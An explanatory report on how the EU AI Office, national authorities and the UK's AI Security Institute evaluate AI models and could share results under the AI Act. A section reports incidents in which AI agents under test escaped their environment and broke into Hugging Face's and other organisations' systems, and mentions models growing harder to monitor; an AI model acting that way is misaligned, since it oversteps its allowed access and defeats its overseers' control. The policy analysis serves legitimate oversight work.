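# How the EU AI Office, national authorities and the UK share AI evaluation, and what it takes to use each other's results

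## Who supervises AI in the EU and the UK, and what an evaluation is

Governments in Europe test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into a computer network, and for weaknesses in the safeguards that developers build around them. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives the EU legal power over models on its market and divides supervision between the European Commission and authorities in the 27 member states. The United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020, has no comparable law. Its AI Security Institute (AISI), a government laboratory, has longer experience of testing but can test models only when their developers agree. Largely the same models reach both markets, so two authorities can easily run the same test on the same model unless one can use the other's result.

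### Models and the systems built on them

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems, and the authority in charge depends on which is involved. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples.

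An AI system is what a person or company uses. It takes in input and works out what to produce, such as a prediction, a text, a recommendation or a decision. ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-5 is a model that has run inside it. If a recruitment firm pays for access to the same model and builds a tool for sorting CVs, that tool is another system, and the firm is a "downstream provider" under the Act.

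Someone testing the model wants to know what it can do at all, for instance whether it can write working attack code. Someone testing the CV sorter wants to know how the product behaves in its setting, for instance whether it ranks women below equally qualified men. Neither test can replace the other, because the recruitment firm's instructions can introduce a bias that no test of the model alone would find, and a filter in a chat product can hide an ability that the underlying model still has.

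The rules also distinguish between systems and models. Rules for systems depend on how they are used. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring, and treats uses such as CV sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring as high-risk, according to the overview in the European Commission's *AI Act*. Duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer and are heavier where the model poses systemic risk. The Act uses this term for large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that arises from capabilities at or beyond the level of the most advanced models. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them and assess their risks.

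The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. National authorities supervise most systems, though fewer than they once expected to. An amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, published in the Official Journal of the European Union, gave the Commission's AI Office exclusive supervision of two groups of systems: those whose provider, or a company in the same group, also made the underlying model, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. With some exceptions, the AI Office therefore supervises a model developer's own chatbot, while a national authority supervises a recruitment firm's CV sorter.

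### The EU's supervisors and their advisers

The AI Office is part of the Commission and has no separate legal existence. Under Article 3 of the Act, references to the Office mean the Commission. A Commission decision of 24 January 2024 set it up, and the European Commission's *Article 64* gives it the job of building the Union's expertise in AI. The decision, on EUR-Lex, lists "tools, methodologies and benchmarks" for evaluating general-purpose models among the Office's tasks. The Office can also evaluate models itself, demand information from their providers and impose sanctions, according to the European Commission's *European AI Office*. Those enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

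Evaluation is a small part of what the Office does. It has six units, some of which promote AI in industry, health and science. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the Office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the AI safety unit, most of them from technical backgrounds (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). A few days before the Office's enforcement powers began, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the number in that unit at 36.

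Every member state must have two kinds of national competent authority. A notifying authority approves and monitors notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess certain high-risk products before their makers may sell them, but does no testing itself. A market surveillance authority oversees products already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, it can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. It must also inform the Commission and the other member states of any measure it takes and of the results of its risk evaluations, so some sharing within the EU is already a legal duty.

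Member states have given the work to very different organisations. Italy's single point of contact is its cybersecurity agency, Latvia's is a consumer protection centre and Lithuania's is the telecoms regulator. *Art. 70 AI Act* (ai-act-law.eu) requires each state to give its authorities adequate money, staff and technical means. States had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, Marcelin found eight of the 27 states on the Commission's list of contact points.

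The AI Board, established by *Article 65*, has one representative from each member state, one of whom chairs it. Under the same article, the AI Office provides the secretariat and prepares the agenda. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) names Jean Carberry as chair. According to the European Commission, the Board met for the tenth time on 18 November 2026 and has sub-groups in which national authorities work together. The Board advises and coordinates, so it cannot order a test or decide whose result counts, but it can bring 27 administrations closer to asking for the same evidence.

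The scientific panel is meant to give supervisors expertise they may lack. Its legal basis is Article 68 of the Act and a 2025 implementing regulation. The Commission announced the panel's 60 independent members in June 2026, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*. They serve in a personal capacity for renewable terms of 24 months. According to the Commission, their tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, advising on how to classify and evaluate models, and supporting market surveillance. National authorities may also call on the panel, although they may have to pay the experts' fees. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of models. A separate advisory forum lets industry, academia and civil society give their views on a broader range of questions.

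### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British government founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The minister who renamed it told the UK Parliament that "security" better described what the staff had always done, and that their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias and discrimination. This limits how useful British results are to the EU, because systemic risk under the AI Act includes harm to fundamental rights. Even a full set of AISI findings on a model would not cover everything the AI Office has to assess.

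The AI Security Institute (AISI) now answers to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of the British government. Until July 2026 it was a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and older documents and AISI's home page still list it there. That month the Prime Minister divided the department's functions among other departments and moved responsibility for AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to the government fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Later announcements reflect the move, such as the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

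The institute has no legal basis of the kind the EU bodies have. As *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out, it is a team inside a government department, and only new legislation could let it compel a company to hand over a model. It relies on developers' goodwill, which proved unreliable in the autumn of 2026, when the institute lost early access to new models for 17 days.

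AISI does have a head start, having existed for nearly three years when the AI Office's enforcement powers began. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, it has identified dozens of vulnerabilities by evaluating models before release. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the British minister for AI, Narayan (2026), counted over a hundred technical experts on its staff. That is far more than Virkkunen's 40, though the comparison is rough because her figure covers one unit rather than a whole institute.

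### An evaluation from start to finish

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, an authority might use one to find out whether a new model could help a moderately skilled attacker break into a company's network.

Testers first need access to the model. The developer usually gives them a connection to it, and less often a copy of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. The testers may receive the version that customers will use, with its refusals and filters in place, or one without them, which shows the underlying ability more clearly. They record the exact version, the dates, the active safeguards and any conditions the developer attached. Another authority needs that record to know which version and test conditions the result applies to. Developers keep adjusting a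 model before and after release, so a finding from June may not hold for the version on sale in September.

The testers then choose or write the tasks. Here they might build a set of simulated networks, each with a protected file that the model has to reach, and time human professionals on the same job for comparison. These tasks are the most reusable product of an evaluation, because a second authority could run them unchanged and save months of work. But testers have reason to limit who sees them. If the solutions leak onto the internet, a later model may learn them in training, and its score will then partly reflect memory. A good test of attack skills may also be useful to attackers.

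The result can also depend heavily on elicitation, which means the prompts, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out the model's full ability. If a model solves a task in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Two competent authorities could therefore correctly report 20% and 89% for the same model on the same task if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten. A low score is especially hard to interpret from outside, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Another authority can tell which only if it has the prompts, the tool set-up, the number of attempts and the budget.

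Scoring is simple when a task has a definite end, such as reaching a protected file. Free-form answers, such as advice to an attacker, are harder to score because a human expert or a second AI model has to grade them against written criteria, and graders disagree. This step produces the scores for each task, the criteria and the transcripts, which are complete logs of what the model wrote and did. Transcripts are probably the most valuable thing one authority can give another after an evaluation. The second authority can use them to grade the work again by its own standards, or to discover that the model failed several tasks because a simulated server had crashed.

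Evaluators can exchange such records more easily when they use the same software. AISI publishes its testing framework, Inspect, as open source, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, already use it.

Finally, the testers write a report in which they use the scores to judge risk. For example, AISI tested the cyberattack abilities of leading models and published its finding that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights anyone can download, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. An official in another country can use that finding immediately to estimate, say, how soon a dangerous ability seen in a closed model will be freely available. Checking the finding requires the tasks, the settings and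 the transcripts. Any authority can download the two open models and run the test again, but to retest a closed model before its release, it has to ask the developer for access.

### Four degrees of sharing

Authorities can share this material to four different degrees, and an imagined case of each shows how the commitment grows.

- Exchanging information: AISI tells the AI Office that it has found a way round a model's safeguards, and the AI Office decides for itself whether to look into it.
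- Using common methods: AISI and the AI Office each test a model with the same tasks, tools and number of attempts, so that they can compare their scores.
- Reliance: the AI Office takes AISI's findings on cyberattacks into account in its own decision and spends its testing time on another risk, but stays free to reach a different conclusion.
- Mutual recognition: the EU and the UK sign a binding agreement under which each must accept test certificates from the other's approved laboratories.

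Reliance, the middle level of commitment, requires the most paperwork per case. A short report is enough for exchanging information. An authority that relies on another's result needs far more, because it may have to defend its decision in court and so needs to know how the other side reached its answer. Under mutual recognition, each certificate can be brief because the two sides have already agreed on standards and on who may test.

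*Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible joint work between the AI Office and AISI by how closely the two would cooperate, from full collaboration through coordination and communication to deliberate separation. It suggests that coordination may work best for some aspects of evaluation, namely consistent metrics, clear policies on who evaluates what, and regular meetings to interpret results. It also notes that AISI handles companies' proprietary information while the AI Office is a regulator. That difference could matter more than any technical one, because developers let AISI test their models by choice and may refuse if they expect the findings to reach an authority that can fine them.

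## The AI Office's power to evaluate models and its first months of enforcement

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to make developers of general-purpose models answer its questions, open their models to its testers, and change or withdraw a model. By early December it had used only the power to ask questions.

Developers' duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Office gained the power to enforce them. Models already on the market at that point generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law-firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). During the first year, the Office relied on what it calls technical compliance dialogues, which are discussions with providers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission describes these dialogues as its "first tool of choice" and expected, if anything, to hold more of them after August 2026.

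A national authority that needs a general-purpose model examined has to ask the Commission to do it, under *Article 88* of the Act.

### Alerts and requests for information

The scientific panel can start the procedure by sending a "qualified alert". The European Commission's *Article 90* allows this when the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at Union level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category. According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of members must agree, which means 31 of the 60 experts. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons, and it may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative.

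Article 90 does not limit the panel to European evidence. If AISI published a finding that a model could help attackers break into power grids, the panel could base an alert on it. This is probably the easiest way for a British result to enter the EU's procedure, because the panel needs only a reason to suspect a risk, and the Commission then investigates the matter itself. The Office can also act without an alert.

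The AI Office usually starts with a request for information. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and anything else needed to judge whether it is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A company's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible for what they write. The scientific panel can also prompt a request if it needs the information for its own work.

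That wording seems wide enough to cover reports that outside testers have given to a developer. The AI Office might therefore obtain an AISI report from the company that received it, without asking the UK government. It may not want to, because developers might then share less with AISI.

### Access to the model

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to evaluate a model itself on either of two grounds, but it must consult the AI Board first. The Office can check whether a provider is complying only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at Union level, in particular after an alert from the panel.

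The Office can evaluate a model for compliance only if the information it has gathered is insufficient, which gives developers a reason to commission good outside tests. If a company's answers already include thorough results from an independent laboratory, the Office will find it harder to call the information insufficient. These results give no such protection against an investigation of systemic risk, because the condition doesn't apply there.

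Article 92 mentions access through an API (the connection that software uses to send requests to a model) and through other technical means, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the details. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The European Commission may ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and alter the system's state during a test. It may also ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

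Two of the more technical provisions would matter a great deal in practice. The Commission can set minimum connection speeds. A slow connection limits how many attempts testers can make, which can lower a model's score. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise the provider could read the test tasks from its logs.

AISI can demand none of this access.

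### When the Commission may bring in outside experts

The Commission may appoint independent experts for any evaluation under Article 92 without showing that its own staff lack the skills. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, invite applications and keep a standing list of suitable people, or use the EU's ordinary procurement procedure.

Experts must be independent of every AI provider. To judge this, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources; any earlier appointment as an evaluator for the Commission; and any contract with the provider concerned or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider the expert's information security. The provider can submit reasoned objections to an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the expert's independence is in serious doubt or their security measures lapse.

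These rules could exclude many of the people who know the most about testing advanced models, because private evaluators often depend on contracts with the developers for their income. The Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify an evaluator, so the effect will depend largely on how strictly the Commission applies the rules.

The Commission may be able to appoint AISI as an expert, since the regulation neither mentions foreign government institutes nor rules them out. AISI would need to explain its access agreements with developers, though it has no commercial relationship with them. Confidentiality seems to be the harder problem, because EU law requires appointed experts to keep what they learn confidential. If AISI discovered a serious weakness while working for the Commission, it might be unable to tell the rest of the British government.

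### Corrective measures and withdrawal

The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission request three kinds of measure from a provider:

- steps to meet the basic duties of all model providers, such as keeping documentation, respecting copyright and, for companies outside the EU, appointing a representative;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern";
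- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments during those talks, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

The condition on reducing systemic risk limits how the Commission can use another authority's test. If AISI found that users could easily defeat a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons, the Commission could not demand better safeguards under Article 93 on that finding alone. It would first need its own evaluation, by its staff or by experts it had appointed. AISI's finding could still save the Commission a lot of time, because confirming a known weakness takes far less work than finding it.

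The text sets no such condition for withdrawal, except that it must be necessary and appropriate. This is odd because withdrawal is the most drastic of the measures, though a court would surely expect strong evidence for it.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It may do so when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points that way on a first look. The regulation does not require an evaluation beforehand, so a credible test by another authority could matter more here than at any other point in the procedure.

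### The provider's rights and the fines

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94 Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* reproduces Article 94, which gives model providers the rights that companies have under Article 18 of the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under Article 18, an authority must give the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before taking the measure, it must also give the company at least ten working days to make its case, unless the matter is urgent.

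The implementing regulation gives a company facing a fine further rights. The Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. The company may then see the Commission's file. It receives the documents that the findings mention, with other people's secrets removed. A few outside lawyers and technical experts, whom the company must name in advance, can normally see the full documents but may not show them to the company or use them for any other purpose.

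Any authority considering sharing its results with the AI Office would have to study these rules. Anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for such proceedings accepts that the provider's side may get access to them. Confidential material and correspondence from "other competent authorities" are exempt, but the regulation does not define that phrase, and it may not cover AISI, which has no regulatory powers. The Commission may disclose even exempt material if it needs to do so to prove an infringement. If it fined a company because of a score on AISI's private hacking tasks, the company's experts would want to see those tasks and would have a good argument for access. In exceptional cases, the Commission can withhold documents if the harm from disclosure would outweigh the company's need for them in its defence, but AISI could not count on that when deciding whether to share.

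Under Article 101, the maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as PPC Land explains. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would exceed €9 billion, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). A company can be fined even if it hasn't built a dangerous model. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that refusing an information request, answering misleadingly or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own".

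The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each request for information or for access to a model restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### What the Code of Practice asks about outside testing

The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but leaves open whether outsiders take part. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, goes further. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the best-known company not to sign. The Commission has promised signatories more trust and warned other providers to expect more requests for information.

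Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories should have independent outside evaluators test a model with systemic risk, in addition to the developer's own tests. The evaluators must know the relevant risk, have experience of testing models, have suitable information security and agree to protect commercial secrets. A signatory may go without them if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already passed assessment. It may also go without them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

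A government institute can meet these criteria, which concern skill, security and discretion and do not limit the role to private companies or to organisations in the EU. A developer that had let AISI test a model before release could reasonably present that work as its outside evaluation. However, the Code asks for outside testing for each risk separately, so an AISI test of hacking ability would count towards the risk of cyberattacks but not towards, for example, the risk of harmful manipulation.

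The Code also allows AISI's results to reach the AI Office without an agreement between governments, provided that AISI and the developer both consent. Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, and must include any available reports from their outside evaluators unless existing confidentiality commitments prevent it. Evaluators keep control over the publication of their findings.

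These requirements apply to developers. The AI Office can still find that the outside test was not thorough enough, which would give it grounds for an evaluation under Article 92.

### Staff, advisers and contractors

The AI Office can make little use of its right to inspect a model's weights without staff who know how to analyse them. Stan counted 36 people in the safety unit in late July. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them. If both figures are right, about half of the 71 handle legal compliance.

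More staff are coming, but slowly. On 31 July, McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, wrote that the Office was expanding by 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. These appear to be the contract posts that, according to Politis, the Commission had advertised, with about 40 expected to become available across the two units during 2027. By Politis's account, the Office went through its first months of enforcement with roughly the staff it already had. Even with every post filled, the two units would have about 110 people in total. Pour Demain, a non-profit that works on AI policy, has recommended at least 160 for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030, as Christoph reports.

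The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor of computer science at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. His role includes model testing and evaluation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

The Office also buys specialist help. In July 2025 the Commission invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, worth about €9 million and divided into six lots. Five covered particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider risks to society. The sixth was for software to test AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. The average of €1.5 million per lot is enough for a few specialists and some well-made tests, but not for a laboratory on AISI's scale. The implementing regulation allows the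 Commission to appoint experts through procurement, so a contractor could in principle also run a formal evaluation, but it would have to pass the independence check first.

With so few people, the Office has a practical interest in other authorities' results.

### The first requests for information

The Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, whose company represents model providers in the EU, thought the title made them sound simpler than they were. Under EU competition law, a company that receives a "simple request" can be fined for a misleading answer but not for failing to answer. The AI Act has no such exemption, and Article 91 obliges the provider to reply. The Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their heavier duties.

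Virkkunen confirmed the requests that week in an interview with the EU news outlet Euractiv, which Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) summarises. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* noted that she did not name the companies. Not every developer of an advanced model received the security questions, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The questions covered protection against theft of a model by people or by other AI systems, and the monitoring of a model's use after release. More than 30 companies received a separate set of requests about copyright.

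The Office also asked what access developers give outside evaluators and what they do about the evaluators' safety recommendations. These may be the most useful questions in the exercise for sharing results, because full answers would show who has already tested each model, how much those testers could see and whether the developer fixed what they found. The Office would need to know all of that before relying on anyone else's evaluation.

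On 9 October Virkkunen told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether their models run in environments they cannot break out of. The Office had good reason to ask this after events in July.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data sets. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that some of its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. These are the first incidents to show how effective the AI Office's powers are in practice.

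Accounts differ on how the EU found out. Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post, and called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Commission officials told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed them privately before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). These accounts may both be true, since a company can brief the Commission without Parliament hearing of it. In either case, the Office had not detected the incidents itself and had to rely on the companies to report them promptly and fully.

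The Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The main legal dispute about the case is whether those duties cover a model still in testing.

The companies have strong arguments. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as the text in Springlex's *Article 92 Power to conduct evaluations* shows. Article 2 separately excludes testing and development before release, except for testing in real-world conditions. By this the Act means a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, which an escape is not. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, said that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according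 to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a report by Euronews. He also thought it a stretch to claim that a company puts an agent into service when it escapes.

An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a broader reading, saying that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is persuasive as policy but weaker as law, because a provider's duties begin when it places a model on the market, and a model can harm someone in the EU without having been placed on the market there.

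The Commission may have a safer argument. The exclusion for research ends when the provider releases the model, and the provider must then comply with the Act, according to recital 97, quoted in gdpr.blog.hu (2024). A developer that sells the model in the EU must show that it assessed and reduced the risk of losing control of it, and an escape during testing is obvious evidence on that point. Bloomberg's sources similarly said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. Stan also names OpenAI's flagship model, Sol, as one of the two involved. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, the exclusion for work before release would hardly protect OpenAI. Euronews, however, described the incidents as happening before the models reached the EU market.

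OpenAI may also have a defence based on timing, because the break-in took place in July, when its duties already applied but the Commission could not yet impose fines.

If Scannell is right, the Office probably cannot use Article 92 to demand access to any model that its developer has not released. Developers would still choose whether to offer testing before release and to which evaluators, such as AISI. The Office would have to wait for the release or learn the results second-hand.

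### Critics, the Commission's reply and the position in December

OpenAI and Anthropic had provided documents voluntarily. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent each company a formal request, Euronews reported on 14 October. By late November it had followed up by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also wanted information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.

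In early October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within the EU that enforcement was too slow, as well as criticism of its resourcing. It also noted that an ally of Commission president Ursula von der Leyen had attacked the Commission. In November, three non-profit organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the leading computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote to the EU's heads of government. They wanted the Commission to follow its requests with every further step the Act allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, as Uuk reported.

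Virkkunen replied that the existing rules can deal with rogue systems, according to Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026). In Dublin on 14 October she said the Office had begun to enforce them and the Commission was ready to take "all necessary steps". Precedent gives her some support. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened its first formal proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act, against X, within months of the act applying to the largest online platforms in August 2023. None of the early cases he describes led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office is not obviously slower, though it has fewer people and the technology it regulates changes much faster.

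Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc. So no formal evaluation of either company's models had begun over these incidents, and the Commission has not announced one of any other company's model.

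Documents may be more useful than an evaluation for investigating the incidents themselves. An evaluation can show whether a model tends to break out of a test environment, but the Office needs records and logs to find out how well OpenAI had secured that environment in July and what its staff knew. Testers with enough access can, however, measure whether a new model is harder to monitor, and a company's own description is a poor substitute for that measurement. If the replies about monitoring contain too little information, the Office will have the legal ground it needs for its first evaluation under Article 92.

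Anthropic agreed in June to share its advanced model Mythos with the EU, which had been asking for access for months, according to The Next Web.

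## Which authority supervises a product built on a general-purpose model

Since July 2026 the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most products that come from the same company or group as the underlying model, and of products built into very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities supervise most others. Two products that inherit the same fault from the same model can therefore have different supervisors, and one supervisor may hold evidence that the other needs.

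### The division of work since July 2026

The original AI Act already let the AI Office supervise a system when the same provider had developed both the system and its underlying model, but it did not expressly exclude national authorities (2024 text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 75 Mutual Assistance, Market Surveillance and Control of General-Purpose AI Systems*). The amending law known as the AI Omnibus expressly excluded them. It was published in the Official Journal of the European Union on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July.

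The Office's exclusive role covers the providers of the systems assigned to it. It covers a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses a system in its work, only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. An employer that screens applicants with a developer's chatbot therefore stays under national supervision, while the Office supervises the developer.

National authorities also keep four kinds of system that would otherwise go to the AI Office because the model's developer made them:

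- systems related to products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery;
- safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and road traffic;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice, such as tools that help judges apply the law.

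The exception for police, border authorities and financial institutions applies only "insofar as" their systems fall under Article 74(6), which deals only with financial institutions (European Commission, *Article 74*). Read literally, the exception would never apply to a police force. Lawmakers probably meant the condition to apply to financial institutions alone. The problem will rarely matter because few police forces develop their own general-purpose models.

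None of the four exceptions applies to systems built into very large platforms or search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor supervises the systems that EU institutions use.

### What authorities can enforce, and when

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026 and August 2027. The stated reasons are that technical standards were late and member states were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are as follows.

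| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans, including those on social scoring and on emotion recognition at work |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot; the AI Office and national authorities begin enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material; providers of older content generators must mark their output as AI-made |
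| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, exam scoring and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

National authorities can therefore already act against banned practices and breaches of the transparency rules, unless the AI Office supervises the system. Breaking the transparency rules carries the same maximum fine that model providers face, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An authority could probably act against a tool that claims to read job applicants' emotions on video, because the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces. It cannot yet use the high-risk rules against a CV sorter that ranks women below equally qualified men, though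 equality and data protection law may already forbid such ranking.

The delay also limits national authorities' access to evidence. In slides circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission told member states that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply. The Act's special rights to a provider's data sets and source code concern high-risk systems, as does the main procedure for getting information about the underlying model, so authorities can make little use of either before December 2027.

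A provider that has sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling that system without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption may not last long for a product that runs on a general-purpose model, because the provider will want to switch to newer models, and a regulator could well call that a significant change.

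### A French hiring tool and a Spanish complaint

In a hypothetical case, a French company launches a tool in January 2028 that ranks job applicants. The tool runs on a model from an American developer that has no stake in the French company. A Spanish supermarket chain uses the tool, and in April several women over 50 complain to the Spanish market surveillance authority that the chain never shortlists them.

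The high-risk rules apply because the tool went on sale after 2 December 2027. The French company will have done its own assessment before launch, because among the listed high-risk uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, can currently require an outside assessment. The Spanish authority may therefore be the first outsider to test the tool.

The European Commission's *Article 79* requires a national authority to evaluate a system if it has sufficient reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The Spanish authority does not have to leave the case to its French counterpart. Marcelin notes that EU data protection law, by contrast, has a "one-stop shop" for cross-border cases. If the Spanish authority finds a risk to fundamental rights, it must also involve the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality body.

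The authority can ask the French company for documentation and for the data used to train and test the tool. It can get the source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the tool complies, and has first found that tests based on the provider's data and documentation are not enough.

Suppose the authority feeds the tool 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age and sex. The tool ranks the older woman lower in 140 pairs, compared with about 100 if age and sex made no difference. That is strong evidence of bias, but it doesn't show where the bias comes from. The French company is responsible for its tool either way, so the authority may be able to finish the case without looking at the model. But it needs to know the cause to judge whether a proposed fix will work. New instructions could solve the problem in days if the company's prompts caused it. If the bias comes from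 the model, other hiring tools built on it may have the same fault.

The French company should be able to supply some of this information. The Act requires it to have a written agreement with the model's developer about the information and technical access it needs to comply, and the Omnibus made breaching this duty punishable by a fine. Offering a general-purpose model under an open-source licence does not exempt its developer.

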